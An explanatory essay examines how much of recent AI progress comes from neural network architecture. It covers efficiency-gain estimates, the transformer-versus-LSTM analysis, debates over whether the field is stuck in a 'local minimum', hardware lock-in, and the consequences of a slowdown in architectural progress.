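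These comparisons show that attention isn't necessary for accurate image classification, but design may still matter, because both teams used much improved convolutional networks. Smith and colleagues also relied on published scores for the transformers instead of retraining them.

Unequal comparisons have also affected metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two inputs are. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) found that most of the gains claimed for newer methods disappeared under equal conditions.

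### How much progress came from architecture?

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a new method needs to match an old one. If a new network reaches the old one's loss with a tenth of the computation, the efficiency gain is tenfold. This measure includes gains from training methods and data as well as architecture.

Estimates of how fast language model training is becoming more efficient differ widely. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency doubled every eight months, or rose by a factor of about 2.8 a year, for a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In December 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI put the yearly factor at about 6, with a range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. The rate is hard to estimate partly because newer methods usually appear in larger models, which makes it difficult to separate the effect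 of the method from that of size.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to divide this progress among its causes. They changed the components of a small transformer one at a time, including its activation function, normalisation, position encoding and optimiser. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network common in language models before 2017. At the smallest scale, the full set of changes from the LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raised the total to only about 76, far below 22,000.

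Their explanation for the gap is that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation C. The part of the loss that training can remove falls roughly as C to the power −α. If the transformer has a larger α than the LSTM, the efficiency gain from switching is

$$f(C)\propto C^{\,1-\alpha_{\mathrm{LSTM}}/\alpha_{\mathrm{transformer}}}$$

For example, if the exponents are 0.08 and 0.10, the gain grows as C to the power 0.2, so using 100,000 times as much computation makes the gain ten times as large. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared an early transformer with one that had the later improvements to its components, they found that those improvements helped by about the same factor at every size they tested.

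They then extrapolated the gains to the amount of computation that developers used for notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Smaller changes combined | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

If this is right, one architectural change accounts for most of the progress they could explain, and later changes to the transformer account for little. The second row is a change in how developers allocate computation, not in architecture. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate, and better data or designs that the study left out could explain the difference.

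The extrapolation spans a factor of more than 100,000 in training compute. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and, at the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, would take about 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train. The 2023 figure is 1.3 × 10²². Over that range, a small error in either exponent would change the factor of 352 considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and a similar effort might have improved the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two largest sources still accounted for most of the total, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers.

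The method of measurement has limits too. It counts only computation during training, so it doesn't capture gains from designs that make a finished model more efficient to run. It also relies on loss, which can rise only slightly when a model's performance drops sharply. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, replacing softmax with a simpler function raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut benchmark accuracy by 16 points. Gundlach and colleagues covered innovations only up to 2023, so they left out most of the changes to attention and the residual path in current open models.

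The measured rate of progress also depends on which old method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the design, the models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with size. But their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about 2x. A steady rise in measured efficiency can therefore come from larger budgets alone.

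### Is the transformer holding back better designs?

Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers*, a debate announced for May 2026, put Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, against three advocates of newer designs. One of them, Llion Jones, also co-invented the transformer and is now chief technology officer of the Japanese company Sakana AI. In a podcast that Antoine Buteau quotes, Jones said he worries the field is "stuck in this local minimum". A local minimum is a solution that every small change makes worse, even though a better one exists further away.

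Most small changes to the transformer fail to improve it in controlled tests, which fits this view. A very different design might also need its own optimiser, training settings and software before it could compete. But small changes would fail just as often if the transformer were close to the best possible design. Jones told MUFG, a Japanese bank, that research on transformers still has enormous value, particularly for writing software.

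Mathias Lechner, chief technology officer of Liquid AI and another speaker in the debate, holds that different hardware needs different designs. The strongest argument for this view is memory use. Suppose a transformer has 32 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each, at two bytes per number. A text of 100,000 tokens then needs about 13 gigabytes for keys and values alone, which is more memory than many phones have. A linear layer avoids this growth because its state has a fixed size. A data centre can supply the extra memory needed for exact recall, so the best design for a phone may not be the best for a server. On this view, the transformer could remain dominant in large models while other designs take over elsewhere.

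Others think the choice of architecture matters less than people assume. When Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues asked several researchers whether transformers were the way forward, for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Zachary Lipton answered that a similarly massive effort behind something closer to a traditional recurrent network might have achieved similar results. He credited much of the recent progress to parallel computing, web-scale data and training methods. The image results support him, and so do hybrid language models such as Kimi K3, in which most layers keep a fixed-size state as recurrent networks do. The main evidence against him is Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM experiments, which suggest that some architectures fall further behind as training compute grows. Lipton could reply that nobody has tuned a traditional recurrent network at the largest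 scale.

The remaining possibility is that progress comes steadily from many small changes, as it did in other kinds of computing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two types of mathematical problem-solving. The review found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through incremental improvements. Grace warned that her estimates were probably optimistic because fast-moving problems attract more attention. ConvNeXt and the small gains in Zhao and colleagues' larger models fit the same pattern. But small gains overlap, as the difference between 7.9 and 21.7 shows, so a long list of improvements can add up to much less than it seems.

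### Why better designs might go unused

A design can lose because existing chips and software run it badly, which Sara Hooker calls the "hardware lottery". In Narang and colleagues' tests, product key memory, which looks up a few stored values for each token, reached a lower loss than the standard transformer but trained 14 times more slowly. Their software had no efficient way to run it. Alex Smola told Goldblum and colleagues that chipmakers have built support for transformers into most deep-learning hardware. He thought a replacement would have to be either much better, or somewhat better and able to use the same hardware support. He expected this to take five to ten years.

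Testing at scale is also expensive. Each of Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter runs took 16 hours on one machine with eight accelerators. A 3-billion-parameter run took about three days on two machines, or about nine times as much machine time. Frontier models are far larger, so few groups can afford to test a new design at full size. A design that was worse than the transformer in small models but better in large ones would probably never get a large test.

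Career incentives may add to the problem. VentureBeat reports that Jones asked whether researchers on very high salaries feel free to try speculative ideas or feel pressure to "go for the low hanging fruit". He wants companies to explore more and share their findings, even if this puts them at a competitive disadvantage. His concern about incentives is plausible, but it comes from one executive, whose company's strategy depends on finding alternatives.

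Finally, some innovation may be hidden, because leading laboratories do not publish the full designs of their closed models. Outsiders can measure only what appears in papers and open models, so a fall in published gains could mean that researchers are finding less or that companies are publishing less of what they find. Unpublished innovations in closed models could also account for the part of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could not explain.

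### What a slowdown would mean

A stable architecture would give theorists more time to study it, which they need if, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues, capabilities advance faster than scientific understanding. Developers can improve performance without a mature theory because they can train systems directly on the measures by which they judge them. But stability alone may not be enough, since residual networks have been in common use for more than a decade and most proofs about adversarial examples still concern much simpler networks. A theory of one architecture would also leave open how deep learning works in general. Nakkiran told Goldblum and colleagues that researchers want a theory of deep learning as a whole, not just of residual networks or transformers, but lack a precise definition of a deep network.

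If most systems share one design, they may also share its weaknesses. Adversarial examples transfer more easily between similar architectures, so an attacker could develop an attack on an open model and use it against a closed one. More varied designs would make such transfer harder but not eliminate it, since attacks also transfer between different architectures with similar training. Convolutional networks and transformers both fail under standard attacks when trained in the usual way, so there is little reason to expect a new architecture to be robust unless its designers make robustness a goal.

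A long period with one dominant design would also make alternatives harder to develop. Each year of improvements to transformer hardware, software and training settings raises the standard that a new design has to meet. If the benefits of better algorithms grow with scale, they go mainly to the companies with the largest computing budgets, which leaves smaller groups with less chance of making the next discovery.

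Slower progress in architecture would not necessarily mean slower progress in AI. Capabilities rose quickly from 2024 to 2026, while the leading open models remained transformers or close relatives of them. Much of the improvement came from other changes, such as the move to reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this move helped about as much as using ten times more computation in initial training. It required new training methods rather than a new architecture, though it made the models more expensive to run.

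Progress may depend more on the supply of computation than on new designs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only while there is enough computation to use them. In that case, even a sudden leap in algorithm quality would bring limited gains until developers built more computing capacity. If much of the measured algorithmic progress has come from running the same designs at larger scale, limits on chips or energy would slow that progress too.
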